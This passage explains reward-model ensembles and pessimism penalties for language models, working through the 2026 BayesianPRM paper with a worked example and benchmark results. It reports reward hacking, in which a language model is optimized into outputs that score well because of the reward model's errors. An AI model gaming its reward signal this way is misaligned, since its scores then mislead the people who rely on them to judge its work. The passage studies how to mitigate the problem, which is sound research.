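The penalty also has less to correct as the log grows. A log of 30 steps misses the fourth action about 40 per cent of the time, and one of 170 steps does so less than 1 per cent of the time. The penalty shrinks without retuning, because the SD it multiplies shrinks with the data. Guo proves that, in any given state, the penalty adds no more to the agent's shortfall than the amount it deducts from the best action that the log supports. This deduction is small for a well-covered action, but it can be large enough to stop the agent from choosing a good action that is rarely logged.

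### Averaging over reward models

Developers of language models face a similar choice between averaging and a penalty. They often train a reward model, a network that predicts how good an output is, and then optimize the language model to score well on it. The language model tends to find outputs that score well because of the reward model's errors, a problem called reward hacking. An obvious Bayesian response is to train several reward models, treat them as a rough posterior and average their scores.

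Early work suggested that reward model ensembles help only partly. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles help to mitigate the problem of optimizing a reward model too hard.

Averaging the models' predictions removes errors they make independently, but not errors they share. A worst-case rule doesn't remove shared errors either, because it can correct an overestimate only if at least one model predicts a lower value.

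*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines averaging with a penalty and measures what each contributes. The paper's reward model scores a partial solution by the probability that continuing from it will lead to a correct answer. A user can generate 16 solutions and keep the one with the highest score.

They identify two reasons why such scores are wrong. The first is the epistemic uncertainty of a model with limited training data. The second is that the training data often come from a strong language model, while a weaker one does the work later, so the scores reflect the strong model's chances of success and are too high for the weak one. Qiao and colleagues confirmed this by having a small language model continue partial solutions 16 times each. The predicted scores were too high on average, especially for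 unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Their method, BayesianPRM, works in three stages.

1. Several small networks, built on one shared language model, each predict the chance of success. A different fixed random component in each one keeps their predictions apart.
2. Another network assigns a weight to each prediction according to how well that predictor would explain success counts on held-out data. The result is a tempered posterior with a power of 1/β₁.
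3. The method then multiplies each weight by e^(−score/β₂) and rescales, which shifts weight towards the pessimistic predictions. The imaginary opponent in the discussion of exponential utility distorted the agent's beliefs in the same way, with 1/k in place of β₂.

With three equally weighted predictors and β₂ at 0.2, the third stage has the following effect on three candidate answers:

| Answer | The three predictions | Average | Average after the third stage |
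|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The penalty moves B below A because the predictors disagree about B, but it does not affect C. If all three predictors overrate C for the same reason, neither averaging nor the penalty will reveal the error. The overestimate that comes from a strong language model's training data is largely of this kind, since every predictor learns from the same labels. The penalty can reduce that overestimate only where the predictors also disagree.

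Qiao and colleagues then measured how often the best-scoring of 16 solutions was correct, in per cent:

| Benchmark | One ordinary reward model | Weighted average only | Weighted average with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 32.6 | 35.1 | 35.9 |
| MathVerse (vision only) | 50.8 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| MathVista | 69.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| MMStar | 67.5 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Average | 55.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 |

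Averaging alone beat the single model clearly on one benchmark and slightly on another, and made almost no difference on the other two. Adding the penalty improved results on all four, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. These gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the improvement across all four benchmarks is stronger evidence than any single gain. On this evidence, adding a penalty to averaging helps slightly.

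Picking the best of 16 answers also puts far less pressure on a reward model than training a language model against it, so these results are weak evidence about reward hacking during training. Kwa and colleagues' analysis of heavy-tailed errors gives a reason to expect that penalizing departures from a base policy won't prevent it either.

A Bayesian could object that the penalty compensates for a mistake in the model. The reward model should predict the success of the language model that will actually do the work, and a correction for the difference belongs in the likelihood. Two other methods from 2026 move in this direction by fitting a correction to a separate calibration set, so that data determine its size. BayesianPRM does not need such a set, but its designers have to choose β₁ and β₂.
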